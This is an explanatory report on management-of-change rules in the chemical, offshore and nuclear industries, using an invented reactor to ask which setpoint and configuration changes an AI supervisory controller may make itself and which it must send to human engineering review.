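# Operational control and engineering modification: when an automated system should send a proposed action to human change review

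## How a plant is designed, operated and changed

Operational control means running an industrial plant as it stands, which includes holding temperatures and pressures, starting pumps and answering alarms. Engineering modification means changing the plant itself, including its software and approved limits as well as its pipes and vessels. Industries with serious hazards separate the two. Operators run the plant minute by minute on their own authority. Engineers are responsible for modifications, and must write down what they propose and have other people review it before anyone changes the plant. In the US chemical industry, a federal rule requires a written procedure for this, known as management of change (MOC). Automated controllers have handled operational control for decades. Software built on artificial intelligence may also be able to modify the plant, so someone has to decide which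 of its proposed actions it may carry out itself and which it must send to a human reviewer.

### An invented reactor

A chemical reactor with a cooling jacket serves as an example. The plant and its numbers are invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. The reactor's target temperature is 80 °C, and operators may set it anywhere from 75 to 85 °C. An alarm sounds at 90 °C, and an automatic trip shuts the reaction down at 95 °C. The vessel's design temperature, the highest it is rated for, is 120 °C. An AI supervisory controller may change the target temperature, for example to improve yield or reduce energy costs.

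The reaction gives off heat, which makes it go faster and give off more heat. HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, says such exothermic reactions are particularly demanding to control because they tend to be unstable and the loss of a single supporting service can start a runaway. One of its examples is an agitator that loses its blades. The shaft keeps turning, so a shaft-speed gauge shows nothing wrong, while the contents lose less and less heat to the cooling system.

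### The layers of control

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes automatic control as a loop in which a sensor measures a physical property, a controller works out a response from the measurement and a target value, and an actuator such as a valve or motor carries out the response. On the reactor, a probe reads 81 °C, the basic controller compares that with the 80 °C target, and the cooling valve opens a little further. Nobody approves this movement, because loops repeat at intervals of milliseconds to minutes, too often for a person to approve each adjustment.

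The setpoint is the target value. The control algorithm is the rule that determines how far a valve moves for each degree of error. Changing the setpoint only changes the target temperature, while changing the algorithm changes how the equipment responds to error.

Loops can also be layered, so that one loop supplies the setpoint for the next. A supervisory controller is software, possibly an AI model, that chooses setpoints for the basic controllers below it. The reactor's supervisory controller only writes a setpoint, and the basic controller adjusts the cooling valve to meet it.

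If the temperature still reaches 90 °C, the alarm alerts a person, who has until 95 °C to correct the problem before the trip fires. HSE wants trips to be sufficiently independent of the control system that the same fault does not disable both, and not to reset themselves without good justification. Many plants also have interlocks, which block commands that might start a hazard, whether they come from an operator or a controller.

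Authority over these layers varies from site to site, but three roles usually hold it. Operators run the plant from the control room. Control engineers look after the algorithms, their tuning and the sequence logic. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Configuration Management* (2016), a standard written mainly for the department's nuclear facilities, describes the third role, the design authority, as the person who formally approves the drawings, calculations and specifications and is responsible for the technical adequacy of the design.

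| Layer | On the invented reactor | Who normally has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and valve | Temperature probe, cooling-water valve | Maintenance staff keep them working; the design authority settles what they must be able to do |
| Basic controller | Holds the temperature at 80 °C | The operator chooses the setpoint; the control engineer chooses the algorithm and tuning |
| Supervisory controller | The AI, which may move the setpoint | The operator can take over from it; the control engineer configures it |
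| Alarm and operator response | 90 °C | The operator responds; engineers fix the threshold |
| Trip | 95 °C | The design authority, after formal review |

### Which number is the limit?

The reactor has four temperatures above its setpoint, and a newcomer could reasonably call any of them "the limit". People in the industry also use the term loosely. In Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, two process-safety consultants describe plants that keep a single set of limits without specifying what kind they are, and plants that present their alarm settings as the limits although many alarms exist only to protect product quality. They also dislike the common phrase "safe operating limits" because it blurs the distinction in US regulation between operating limits and safe limits.

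The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) more or less distinguishes operating limits from safe limits. Its glossary entry *Operating Limits* defines them as the values within which a process should normally stay, usually for quality or efficiency, but adds that they may incorporate the safe limits. AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines safe upper and lower limits as the design limits of the equipment. By these definitions, the reactor's operating limits are 75 and 85 °C and its safe upper limit is 120 °C.

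HSE uses "safe operating limits" for the boundary that the trips protect, which on the reactor lies between those two. That sense is the most useful for deciding what a controller may do, so safe operating limits here are the analysed upper and lower bounds within which a process may run. The reactor's upper limit is 95 °C. On a real plant, engineers would probably set the trip somewhat below the limit, because a hot reaction keeps heating for a while after the trip acts. The 25 degrees between the trip and the vessel's rating are margin, and nobody has permission to operate there.

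Ambiguous labels matter more once software uses them. An operator who finds "max 120" in a table for an 80 °C reaction may well ask somebody what it means, but a program will request clarification only if its developers built it to.

### Design basis and configuration

Each of these numbers should have a justification. A plant's design basis is the set of functions, conditions and limits that its designers had to meet, together with the analysis showing that they met them. It explains why a requirement has a particular value.

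The U.S. Department of Energy illustrates this with a pump. The design basis calls for 160 gallons a minute, but the design requirement is a pump rated at 200, perhaps because the engineer wanted a margin or because a pump already on the market had that rating. If someone offers a pump rated at 180, an engineer who knows only the 200 figure cannot tell whether it would be adequate. The 160 figure shows that, at least for flow, the new pump meets the design basis and the swap needs no new design analysis. The swap is still a change, and the records must be updated to reflect it.

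A plant's configuration is its equipment, software, settings and documents as approved at a given time. Configuration management is the discipline of keeping the design requirements, the physical plant and the documents in agreement for as long as the plant exists. This matters because engineers calculate from drawings. If a drawing still shows a valve that a maintenance crew removed three years ago, the next calculation will assume the valve is still there.

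The department therefore counts any alteration or addition to the physical configuration, the documents or the design requirements as a change, even if it is temporary.

### Why operators may act at once and engineers must document

A safety analysis covers a particular plant, with a specific vessel, cooling capacity and trip temperature. The analysts work out what happens if the valve sticks or the operator responds badly, and check that the remaining layers of protection are adequate. An operator who later moves a setpoint within the permitted range is acting in a situation the analysts have already examined. AIChE's definition of normal operation similarly includes any task between start-up and shutdown that supports continued running within the safe upper and lower operating limits.

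This freedom does not depend on operators being right. HSE's typical assumption is that an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, and one time in a hundred at the very best. Nor does HSE let anyone claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. It treats such a failure as the beginning of an accident rather than as a layer of protection. Suppose that a trip fails one time in a hundred, an invented figure but a plausible one. The rate at which a control failure gets past both the operator and the trip is then

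10⁻⁵ per hour × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ per hour,

or about once in 11,000 years. A poor response from the operator is already in the sum. It is the 10⁻¹.

The multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. An engineer might save the cost of two instruments by having the controller, the alarm and the trip all read the same temperature sensor. If that sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller reduces the cooling, the alarm stays silent and the trip never fires. For faults of this kind, the alarm and the trip no longer reduce the accident rate, which is simply the rate at which the sensor sticks. Yet nothing in the control room might look different for years after the rewiring. The calculation already allowed for the operator's mistake, but the engineer's change made the calculation itself wrong, and only someone who redid it would find out. The paperwork is needed so that a reviewer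 knows what the proposal would change and which parts of the old analysis relied on it.

A routine adjustment uses the plant as approved, without changing its configuration or analysed limits. A modification alters the configuration, the design basis, or how the plant performs or controls some function. *Management of Change* (2011), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, describes a change more briefly, as something that either shifts the bounds of normal operation or puts the facility into an abnormal situation.

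This line is often easy to apply, but the same slides include a harder case for class discussion, changing a process setpoint within previously established safe operating limits, without giving an answer. In an edition of its standard that has since been superseded, the U.S. Department of Energy (1993) warned that adjusting instrument and equipment setpoints can have adverse secondary effects on safety margins and response times. The difficulty is partly one of vocabulary, since engineers also speak of the "setpoint" of an alarm, a trip or a relief valve, and changing one of those is very different from choosing a new target temperature. But there is also a real difficulty, because a number can stay inside its range while something that depends on it, such as the time a person has to react, gets worse.

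### What AI adds

Plants managed this long before anyone proposed putting an AI model in charge of a setpoint, and the way people work helped a good deal. Operating a plant and modifying it are different jobs, usually done by different people at very different speeds, and a modification takes long enough that somebody tends to ask about it before it is finished.

According to NIST, operators and engineers both use human-machine interfaces, the screens through which people work the plant, to configure setpoints, control algorithms and controller parameters. The equipment therefore does little to distinguish a routine command from an engineering one, and much of the difference lies in who has logged in and what that person's job is. An AI system with broad write access has no job in that sense. It could send a new setpoint and then, just as quickly, a new tuning value or alarm threshold through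 the same interface. A supervisory loop that runs once a minute has 1,440 opportunities a day to do so. Joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber-security agencies, already provides for AI that actively updates control logic.

HSE described expert systems as normally a support tool for operators, and advised any site using a learning system for direct process control to treat it as novel and assess the risks accordingly. That guidance is old enough to refer to parts of IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, as drafts, and its description of expert systems is now more dated than its advice.

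According to the Energy Department's 2016 standard, identifying the mechanisms by which change enters a facility is often the most critical step in controlling change, because a site cannot control a mechanism it has not identified. The department lists design, operations, maintenance and procurement among the usual sources. A supervisory controller that can write to anything beyond its setpoints also belongs on that list, but a site that thinks of it as an aid to operators could easily omit it.

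A site should probably start by giving the AI write access only to the setpoint, the kind of restriction NIST recommends for every user of a control system. This will not be enough in every case, because permissions limit which values the AI can change, while the safety analysis depends on the effects of those changes. The 1993 warning about margins and response times applies even to a setpoint the AI is permitted to move. Some owners will also want the AI to suggest better tuning or wider limits, since much of the financial benefit may come from such changes. The site needs a route for those suggestions, and someone has to be able to distinguish them from the routine adjustments that hold the process at 80 °C.

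## Change and replacement in kind in the process industries

US law has made a version of this distinction for chemical plants since 1992, when OSHA, the federal workplace-safety regulator, issued *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119). According to the notice issuing the rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), Congress had insisted in 1990 that any such rule require written procedures for managing change. The rule applies to processes that hold at least a threshold quantity of certain dangerous chemicals, which for most easily ignited liquids is 10,000 pounds on one site.

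Paragraph (l) of the rule requires employers to write and follow procedures for managing changes. It covers changes to a process's chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and changes to the surrounding facilities that affect the process. The only exception is replacement in kind, defined as a replacement that "satisfies the design specification". Every other change needs review before it is made.

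The rule does not define "change" and sets no minimum size, so a site cannot exempt a change just because it is small. In a letter explaining the rule, OSHA (1996) said that a modification too slight to alter any of the plant's recorded safety information does not need the separate safety review before start-up, but still falls under management of change unless it is a replacement in kind.

OSHA left the wording open on purpose. Its 1992 notice cites the argument that detailed technical specifications in law tend to freeze technology, so the rule prescribes a way of managing hazards and leaves the engineering to the employer. As a result, the same valve can be a replacement in kind at one plant and a change at another if their specifications differ.

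### The offshore rule

Offshore oil and gas operators work under a separate rule, 30 CFR 250.1912, *What criteria for management of change must my SEMS program meet?* (SEMS is the safety and environmental management system that each operator must have). It covers modifications associated with equipment, operating procedures, personnel, materials and "operating conditions". The onshore rule does not mention operating conditions, which are the most important item on the list for a controller that adjusts temperatures and pressures.

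The omission probably matters less than it seems. In a 2004 handbook explaining the OSHA rule for its own sites, the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) interprets the rule as covering processing conditions, process parameters and control systems. A training handout on OSHA's website, *Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion*, suggests much the same scope, including process conditions or limits, interlocks and computerized systems. Neither document has the force of the rule, but a site that left operating conditions out of its procedure would have to explain why.

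The two rules also test replacements differently. The offshore rule gives the example of a component with "the same performance capabilities" as the old one, while the onshore rule compares the new component with the specification. If a maintenance crew had previously fitted the wrong valve, an identical replacement would fit the offshore example, taken alone, but fail the onshore test because it doesn't meet the specification.

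### What counts as "in kind"

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of AIChE, gives fuller definitions, which Sandia National Laboratories reproduces in its training slides. CCPS defines a change as any addition, process modification or substitute item (person or thing) that is not a replacement in kind. A replacement in kind is an item that meets the design specification, "if one exists", of the item it replaces. It can be identical to the original or an alternative that the specification expressly provides for, as long as the alternative does not adversely affect the function or safety of the item or associated items.

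*AKOSH Program Directive No. 24-04* (Keith, 2024) adopts OSHA's current guidance to its inspectors for use in Alaska. The guidance illustrates replacement in kind with a gasket, the seal between two sections of pipe. A new gasket is a replacement in kind if it satisfies the original's design specification, but one with a different material, composition, shape, size or design needs a management-of-change review. The guidance is not a regulation, but it is a good indication of what an inspector will expect.

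Sandia's slides list ten cases for a class to sort into changes and replacements in kind. The slides don't include answers, so the classifications below are this report's own, based on the definitions.

In one case, a gear pump replaces a piston pump with the same motor, flow capacity and materials. The offshore wording might allow this as a replacement in kind, but a gear pump is a different design, so by the reasoning of the gasket example this is a change unless the specification already names gear pumps as an acceptable alternative. A piston pump delivers liquid in pulses, while a gear pump delivers a nearly steady stream and has closely meshed teeth that grit can damage. The case also leaves out the pressure each pump can produce, which the pipes and relief valves downstream have to withstand. The review may be very short if the liquid is clean and the pressures match.

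In another case, a site replaces a section of pipe with a higher grade of steel. This is also a change, unless the specification already allows the new grade. A higher grade can be worse in some respects. Stainless steel resists rust better than ordinary carbon steel, but it can crack in hot water containing chlorides, and a stronger steel may need a different welding method. OSHA's rule also lists materials of construction among the equipment information that employers must keep on record, so the employer would have to update that record. The slides warn elsewhere that sites must manage proposed improvements like any other change, since they can have unintended consequences.

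Buying the same chemical from a different supplier is harder to classify, because "the same chemical" may mean only the same name and purity. If the specification limits water, metals and stabilisers, and the new supplier's product meets those limits, the purchase is a replacement in kind. If the specification requires only 98% purity, the other 2% may be different, and a trace of the wrong metal could speed up the reaction in a reactor like the invented one. OSHA's handout also mentions changes in packaging, so a switch to different containers might need a review too. The slides do not include the specification needed to classify the purchase.

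### Items with no written specification

Pumps and chemicals usually have specifications, but shift patterns and procedures often do not. For non-physical items like these, CCPS advises the reviewer to consider the existing item's design and functional requirements, even if nobody wrote them down.

The slides include an example that tests this advice well, in which the sampling of a waste stream moves from Monday and Thursday to Tuesday and Friday. The sampling is presumably meant to detect a problem within a few days. Both schedules leave gaps of three and four days, so the new one serves the same purpose and is a replacement in kind. It would be a change if, for example, the plant emptied the waste tank every Monday evening, because the Tuesday sample would then come from a nearly empty tank.

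Going from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts fails the same test, because operators must be alert enough to respond to an alarm, and four more hours at the end of a shift could well affect that. OSHA takes a similar view of staffing in the guidance that Keith adopted, which counts reorganisations and changes in staffing levels or experience as possible triggers for review when they affect a covered process. Hiring a new production supervisor is a replacement in kind only if the new supervisor has the training and experience that the post requires.

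This advice is sensible, but it makes the answer depend on the reviewer. When a requirement is unwritten, two people may reconstruct it differently and have no shared specification to check against. The person who wants the change also has an interest in remembering the less demanding version.

### How limits settle the question for setpoints

A setpoint has recorded limits rather than a design specification in the usual sense, and OSHA requires those limits in two places. The process safety information, a written file on the plant's hazards, technology and equipment, must include safe upper and lower limits for such things as temperature and pressure, with an evaluation of the consequences of deviating from them. The operating procedures must also give operating limits, the consequences of deviation, and the steps to correct or avoid it. If a change affects the information in either document,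 the employer must update that document.

A controller that moves a value within both sets of limits is using the plant as its owners approved it, while one that moves a limit is changing the plant. In practice, an action is a change if it would make any approved document wrong. An action that leaves every document correct may still be a change, because OSHA's 1996 letter keeps some modifications under review even though they don't alter the recorded safety information.

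Sandia's last case is a change to a process setpoint within previously established safe operating limits. This is normally best treated as a routine adjustment. The Energy Department's 2004 handbook makes that less certain, since it lists "changes in process parameters" among process changes without excepting those within limits. A literal reading would require committee review for raising a temperature by one degree. But the handbook also defines a process change as an alteration that could affect the control or integrity of a covered system, and a change that safety analysts have already examined should not do that. It therefore makes more sense to read "process parameters", and "operating conditions" in the offshore rule, as the approved ranges, though neither text says so explicitly.

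The case also mentions only the safe operating limits, not the narrower limits in the operating procedures. The hypothetical reactor shows why both matter. Its operating range is 75 to 85 °C, and its upper safe operating limit is 95 °C. In this example, it holds enough of a listed chemical for the OSHA rule to apply.

Moving the target from 80 to 84 °C is a routine adjustment, because 84 °C is inside both ranges. Moving it to 87 °C is a change, because it exceeds the 85 °C maximum in the operating procedures, even though it is below the alarm, the trip and the safe operating limit. The procedures would have to be rewritten before the plant could routinely run at 87 °C, and the rule explicitly covers changes to procedures. Running a single batch at 87 °C would also require review, because the rule applies to temporary changes too.

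This can seem bureaucratic for the sake of two degrees, so it helps to look at what happens to the heat. As a rough rule, many reactions double in rate for every 10 °C. At the same concentrations, the reactor would then give off heat faster than at 80 °C by a factor of

2^(4/10) ≈ 1.3 at 84 °C, and 2^(7/10) ≈ 1.6 at 87 °C.

The cooling improves much less. With jacket water at 20 °C, the temperature difference that drives heat out of the reactor rises from 60 degrees to 64 at 84 °C or 67 at 87 °C, a gain of 7% or 12%. The engineers who approved the range should have checked that the cooling could cope at 85 °C, where the factor is about 1.4, but they may never have checked the factor of 1.6 at 87 °C. They analysed temperatures up to 95 °C only as brief excursions that the trip would end, so their analysis doesn't cover running at 87 °C for a week. The higher target also reduces the margin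 below the alarm from 10 degrees to 3.

A review might well approve 87 °C, since the cooling may have ample spare capacity and the original 85 °C may have been a cautious round number. But the controller cannot determine either of these things from the fact that 87 is less than 95.

Whether a controller may move to 84 °C without review can also change. Suppose an inspection finds that the vessel wall has thinned. OSHA's guidance to inspectors does not require an immediate shutdown if the employer can show that the equipment is still safe to operate, perhaps by holding the process within tighter limits until the repair. If those interim measures change the equipment or its operation, they need their own management-of-change review. A controller still using last month's range could then move to 84 °C as a routine adjustment, even though the plant no longer allows that temperature.

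### When the specification is missing or incomplete

The argument so far has relied heavily on written specifications, and an experienced plant engineer would object that these are often missing because plants change hands and manufacturers go out of business. Even a surviving specification may omit something its author thought obvious. In such cases, a reviewer checking whether a new part "satisfies the design specification" has little to compare it with.

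An incomplete specification may be worse than a missing one, because it can make people confident that a replacement is in kind when it is not. A 2022 article from AIChE describes the replacement of obsolete pressure transmitters, which measure pressure and send the reading to the control system, on a high-pressure gas injection line. Site staff assumed that the new transmitters were in kind because they were scaled for the same operating range. Several of them then leaked, and investigators found that the pressure rating of the transmitter body, which nobody had compared, had changed. No instrument specialist had taken part in the decision.

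This is a single anecdote with no date or plant name, so it does not show how often such mistakes happen. AIChE also does not say whether a written specification gave the body's pressure rating. If one did, the fault lay with whoever failed to read it, and better documents would not have helped. Either way, the people making the comparison did not know which properties mattered.

AIChE recommends asking a specialist before deciding that something is a replacement in kind. If the question is simple, the specialist can answer it quickly. In the article's example, a company sent a temporary pipe repair to its mechanical engineering group even though the plant engineer was a licensed mechanical engineer. The group knew the service restrictions on a particular connector and had recent experience of how long it could safely stay in use.

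Replacements wrongly labelled "in kind" are also hard to find later. OSHA does not require a management-of-change record to prove that a replacement was in kind, although the employer must keep the equipment information accurate. Reviewers can send back a proposal that didn't need review, with some time lost, but they never see one wrongly labelled in kind. An earlier edition of the Energy Department's handbook, DOE (1996), warns that people are more likely to overlook day-to-day changes, such as substituted parts, than large projects. Operational Sustainability's *Managing Change* (2021), a white paper from a company that sells software for managing change, describes purchasing departments that order parts in inferior materials to save money without realising that this is a change.

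Work can continue even if a specification is missing. If the original technical information no longer exists, OSHA's rule lets the employer develop it again alongside the hazard analysis, in enough detail to support that analysis. For an old pressure vessel with no record of its materials or welding, the guidance to inspectors allows a recalculation that assumes the lowest values applicable to materials of that class and date. Sites should be equally cautious with replacement parts. A site that cannot establish what the old part had to do cannot show that the new one does the same job, so it should treat the replacement as a change.

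DOE warned that an overly restrictive definition of "in kind" may be excessively burdensome and costly. Operational Sustainability estimates that a typical petrochemical plant or refinery handles 200 to 2,000 management-of-change cases a year, and an overly restrictive definition would add trivial ones, such as a gasket with a faded label. DOE advises defining "in kind" by the process-safety issues at the particular facility. For transmitters on a high-pressure gas line, the list of properties that must match would include the body's pressure rating but not the colour of the housing. Someone with the right knowledge has to write the list, but only once for each type of equipment.

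A setpoint range can depend on conditions that nobody wrote down. Engineers who approved a range of 75 to 85 °C, for example, may have assumed a clean cooling jacket and a particular catalyst. After two years of scale buildup on the jacket, 84 °C is still within the range, but the jacket no longer provides as much cooling as they assumed.

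## The nuclear test: does the action affect a design function?

Specifications and setpoint ranges stand in for what equipment has to do, and they fail when they leave something out. The US rule on changes to nuclear plants, 10 CFR 50.59 (*Changes, tests, and experiments*), addresses function more directly. As of 9 July 2026, the version in the eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its regulations, was last amended in December 2024.

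The rule relies on each plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and its procedures and contains the analyses of possible accidents. The company that holds the licence has to keep this safety report up to date. A change is any modification, addition or removal, in the plant or its procedures, that affects one of the following:

- a design function
- the "method of performing or controlling the function"
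- an evaluation showing that the plant will perform its intended functions

A design function is, roughly, something the equipment does that the safety analysis credits or depends on. *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020), from the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), includes any function whose failure would start an accident that the plant must be able to withstand. Equipment can have a design function even if it is not classed as safety-related. For example, a pump controller that only keeps the plant running smoothly can have one if its failure would cut off cooling water.

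Two of NEI's examples show how this test differs from replacement in kind. In one, a plant replaces the analogue transmitters that feed its emergency safety systems with microprocessor-based ones. This would be a change by the reasoning of OSHA's gasket example, because the design is different. But NEI concludes that the replacement does not adversely affect the design function, because the new transmitters are simple, well tested and widely used, and fail only in ways that the old ones could.

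In the other, a plant has two feedwater pumps, each with its own analogue controller, and replaces the controllers with two digital ones running identical software. Each new controller might meet the specification of the one it replaces. But a single software fault could now disable both pumps, which was not possible before, so NEI counts the effect as adverse. Someone comparing each controller with its own specification would probably miss this, because the problem arises from both controllers running the same software.

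A plant uses the rule to decide whether it can approve a proposal alone or needs the regulator's permission, not whether the proposal is safe. According to NEI's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), a final draft of the industry's general guide, engineers should have found the proposal safe and effective before anyone applies the rule.

### Tests and experiments

The rule has a separate category for tests and experiments, which need not involve new equipment. This category covers any activity that uses or controls equipment outside the reference bounds of the design basis, or in a way inconsistent with the safety report's analyses or descriptions.

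The Chernobyl accident shows why this category is necessary. The fourth reactor exploded in April 1986 during a test of whether the turbine, as it ran down, could power cooling pumps until the emergency diesel generators took over. The staff were mostly using equipment the plant already had, but they ran the reactor at much lower power than planned and with too many control rods withdrawn. A review limited to new hardware would not have covered most of that. The reactor's design was also badly flawed, so a better review of the test might not have prevented the accident.

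A supervisory AI could run an experiment in this sense without anyone calling it one. Some optimisers learn by trying new settings and measuring the result. Suppose one of them lowers a coolant flow and raises a temperature at the same time. Each value stays within its own range, but the safety report analyses only one such change at a time. The combination is arguably inconsistent with that analysis, and someone should evaluate it before the AI tries it.

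NEI also treats a test that accompanies a digital upgrade as separate from the upgrade. Approval to install a new controller therefore does not cover a commissioning trial that takes the plant outside its analysed conditions.

### From proposal to decision

Reviewers work through four questions.

1. **Does the rule apply?** A more specific regulation takes precedence where there is one, as for security and emergency plans. Maintenance, including the temporary changes that go with it, comes under a separate rule.
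2. **Would the technical specifications have to change?** These are the operating limits and conditions written into the licence. Changing them always requires the regulator's approval, whatever the answers to the other questions.
3. **Could the proposal adversely affect a design function, or the way the plant performs or controls one?** This is the screening step. If the answer is no, the proposal "screens out" and the plant can proceed under its ordinary design controls.
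4. **Does the proposal meet any of the rule's eight criteria?** This is the full evaluation, for proposals that "screen in".

The third question is narrower than the rule's wording, because "affects" could include improvements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts the industry's approach. Its *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2021) endorses NEI's general guide and a May 2020 version of its digital supplement, with clarifications.

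The word "meet" is easy to misread in the fourth question, since meeting a criterion is what sends a proposal to the NRC. In plain words, a plant needs prior approval if the proposal would:

1. make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent
2. make equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely to malfunction
3. make the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally worse
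4. make the consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally worse
5. make possible a type of accident that the report does not evaluate
6. make possible a malfunction with a result that the report does not evaluate
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel
8. depart from a method of calculation on which the safety analyses rely

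"Consequences" here means radiation dose, as NEI's general guide explains. An accident that wrecked an expensive turbine but released no radioactive material would have no consequences in this sense.

If a proposal meets none of the criteria, the plant can approve it internally, but it must keep a written record of its reasons and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. If the proposal meets any of the criteria, the plant must obtain a licence amendment before making the change. The 1999 revision of the rule introduced the "minimal" threshold so that plants could make small changes without an amendment.

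In draft replies to public comments, the NRC (2020) addressed an anonymous commenter's objection that plants could install computer controls without any review by the regulator. The commenter pointed to the Boeing 737 crashes. The NRC replied that plants must document why a change needs no license amendment and that it inspects how they apply the rule. It also said the aviation case concerned new approvals rather than changes to a licensed facility. This is a partial answer, because a periodic inspection may not find a bad evaluation until the equipment is running.

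### Faults shared between systems

Shared software can defeat redundant equipment, just as a shared temperature sensor would defeat the invented reactor's layers of protection. NEI uses the term "software common-cause failure" for a software fault that disables several redundant copies at once.

A rough calculation shows how much such a fault can matter. Suppose that each of two controllers has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each controller's failures come from a bug in their shared software. The chance of losing both is then about

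(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011,

or 1 in 900. These figures are invented, but the result is typical. A fairly small shared cause makes a double failure eleven times as likely, while each controller looks exactly as reliable as before.

NEI does not treat every use of software as adverse. For a simple device, the screening can rely on thorough testing, a good record and limited functions. Most digital modifications to redundant safety systems screen in, and the plant then judges whether the likelihood of a shared software failure is "sufficiently low". This means much lower than the likelihood of the single failures the safety report considers, and comparable to that of the common causes it leaves out, such as maintenance errors. The judgement depends on the design, the quality of the development process and operating experience.

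If the likelihood is sufficiently low, the software does not trigger the criteria on the frequency of accidents, the likelihood of malfunctions, new types of accidents or new results of malfunctions. NEI rules out this approach for replacing the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down.

The standard would probably be hard for an AI model to meet. A new model has little operating experience, and retraining arguably resets that experience to zero. NEI allows thorough testing to make up for a lack of experience if an analysis also accounts for the untested states. That may be feasible for a transmitter with one input. But a neural network with fifty continuous inputs has too many input combinations to test more than a tiny fraction, and there is no generally accepted way to account for the rest.

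Combining functions in one device can also have an adverse effect. If a plant with two feedwater pumps replaces the many parts of each controller with one digital device per pump, NEI finds no adverse effect from the combination, since the two controllers are still separate. If a single device runs both pumps, the effect is adverse because one failure can now disable both.

The effect can also spread across systems. In another example, a plant puts its feedwater controls and the valves that admit steam to the turbine under one digital system, and the likelihood of a shared software failure is not sufficiently low. The safety report already analyses too little feedwater, too much feedwater, all the steam valves closing and all the steam valves opening, but not the four possible combinations of a feedwater failure and a steam-valve failure. Those combinations need new accident analyses, so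 they count as accidents of a different type and the plant needs a licence amendment.

The same objection applies to a supervisory AI that chooses setpoints for several systems, even if the basic controllers beneath it remain separate. According to NEI, shared resources such as controllers and two-way communications can reduce independence. Even if the site describes the AI as an optimisation layer, reviewers should ask which functions could go wrong together if it sent bad values to all the systems.

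### A worked example: four feedwater valves

NEI's most detailed examples concern the sixth criterion, a malfunction with a different result. One involves upgrading a feedwater control system from analogue to digital. In this kind of plant, hot water from the reactor heats separate feedwater in the steam generators, producing steam that drives the turbine. Too much feedwater cools the water returning to the reactor, which tends to raise the reactor's power.

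The old safety analysis assumed that a failure could open one of the four feedwater valves. In the new system, a software fault could open all four, and the plant has not been able to show that the likelihood of this is sufficiently low. In that case, NEI's procedure has six steps.

1. **Identify the function.** The system keeps the water level in the steam generators within set limits during normal operation.
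2. **Classify it.** This is a design function, because its failure could start an accident that the plant must withstand. It is not one that regulations require or that the safety analyses credit, so the reviewer can go straight to step 5.
3. **Decide whether a new failure analysis is needed.** This does not apply here.
4. **Check whether the required or credited functions still work.** This does not apply either.
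5. **Find the relevant safety analysis.** It is the analysis of an excess-feedwater accident.
6. **Compare the results.** The plant repeats the analysis with four open valves instead of one.

The result is a number called the departure from nucleate boiling ratio. It compares the heat flow at which steam would start to blanket the fuel with the actual heat flow, so a higher ratio is safer. The analysis requires a minimum of 1.30. With one valve open, the lowest value was 1.42, and with four open it is 1.33. The margin has therefore fallen from

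1.42 − 1.30 = 0.12 to 1.33 − 1.30 = 0.03,

a loss of three-quarters. But 1.33 is still above 1.30, so NEI concludes that the upgrade does not create a malfunction with a different result.

The plant's approved safety case is based on the value 1.30, so the plant may use some of the margin above it, even though the initial failure is plainly worse than before. The NRC accepts this comparison, although its earlier guidance did not mention acceptance criteria in this context. It adds that the plant must satisfy every applicable criterion and must take those criteria from its own safety report or the supporting documents. A plant cannot pick a more convenient limit from a general regulation.

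NEI also warns that each example covers only one aspect of a modification. Since a shared software failure is not sufficiently unlikely here, the upgrade might still increase the frequency of an excess-feedwater accident more than minimally. It would then meet the first criterion, and the plant would need the NRC's approval even though the upgrade does not meet the sixth. NEI reaches that result in a separate feedwater example, where nothing compensates for weaknesses in the design.

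The direction of the failure matters too. If the software fault closed all four valves, nothing would need to be recalculated, because the analysis for loss of feedwater already assumes that all four close.

Sometimes a recalculation cannot remove the need for a licence amendment. In one of NEI's other examples, a plant fits the same type of digital voltage regulator to both of its emergency diesel generators. Its safety analyses assume that one failure disables at most one generator. A shared software failure could disable both, so that assumption no longer holds and the plant needs an amendment.

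### Changes to what operators see and do

The rule also covers procedures, including the operator actions and response times that the safety report assumes. A new screen can therefore need review even if the pumps and valves stay the same.

NEI divides an operator's work into noticing that something has changed, assessing the situation, planning a response and carrying it out. Reviewers identify which of these tasks a modification involves, then check whether it makes any of them slower, harder or more prone to error. Replacing a valve's control knob with two arrows on a touch screen involves only carrying out the response. If the operator can still move the valve in 1% steps, NEI finds no adverse effect.

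In another example, flat panels that operators can customise replace fixed meters. An operator could choose a layout that hides an important reading. The safety report describes status indications as continuously available, so the effect is adverse, even though the change may sound like an improvement.

The same panels require four actions to operate a control that previously needed one. NEI's specialists found that operators would take longer but would still respond in a "timely and comparable manner", so NEI screened out the delay. The NRC agreed only on a narrower basis. In its view, a longer response time generally screens in, and can screen out only if it stays within a limit specified in the safety report. If the report allows ten minutes and the task now takes six instead of four, the delay can screen out. If the report gives no time, an expert's opinion that six minutes is soon enough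 is not sufficient to screen it out.

### When an AI makes the same adjustments

Suppose operators adjust feedwater by hand during start-up, as their plant's safety report describes, and the owner wants an AI to take over. Engineers compare the AI with 10,000 past adjustments and find that it would have chosen the same value every time. The valves would receive the same commands, so the owner might say that nothing has changed.

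The rule's definition suggests otherwise, because it includes the method of controlling a function as well as the function itself. NEI's general guide, in a passage the NRC quotes in its 2020 replies, says more explicitly that reviewers should conservatively treat a change from manual to automatic action, or the reverse, as adverse and screen it in.

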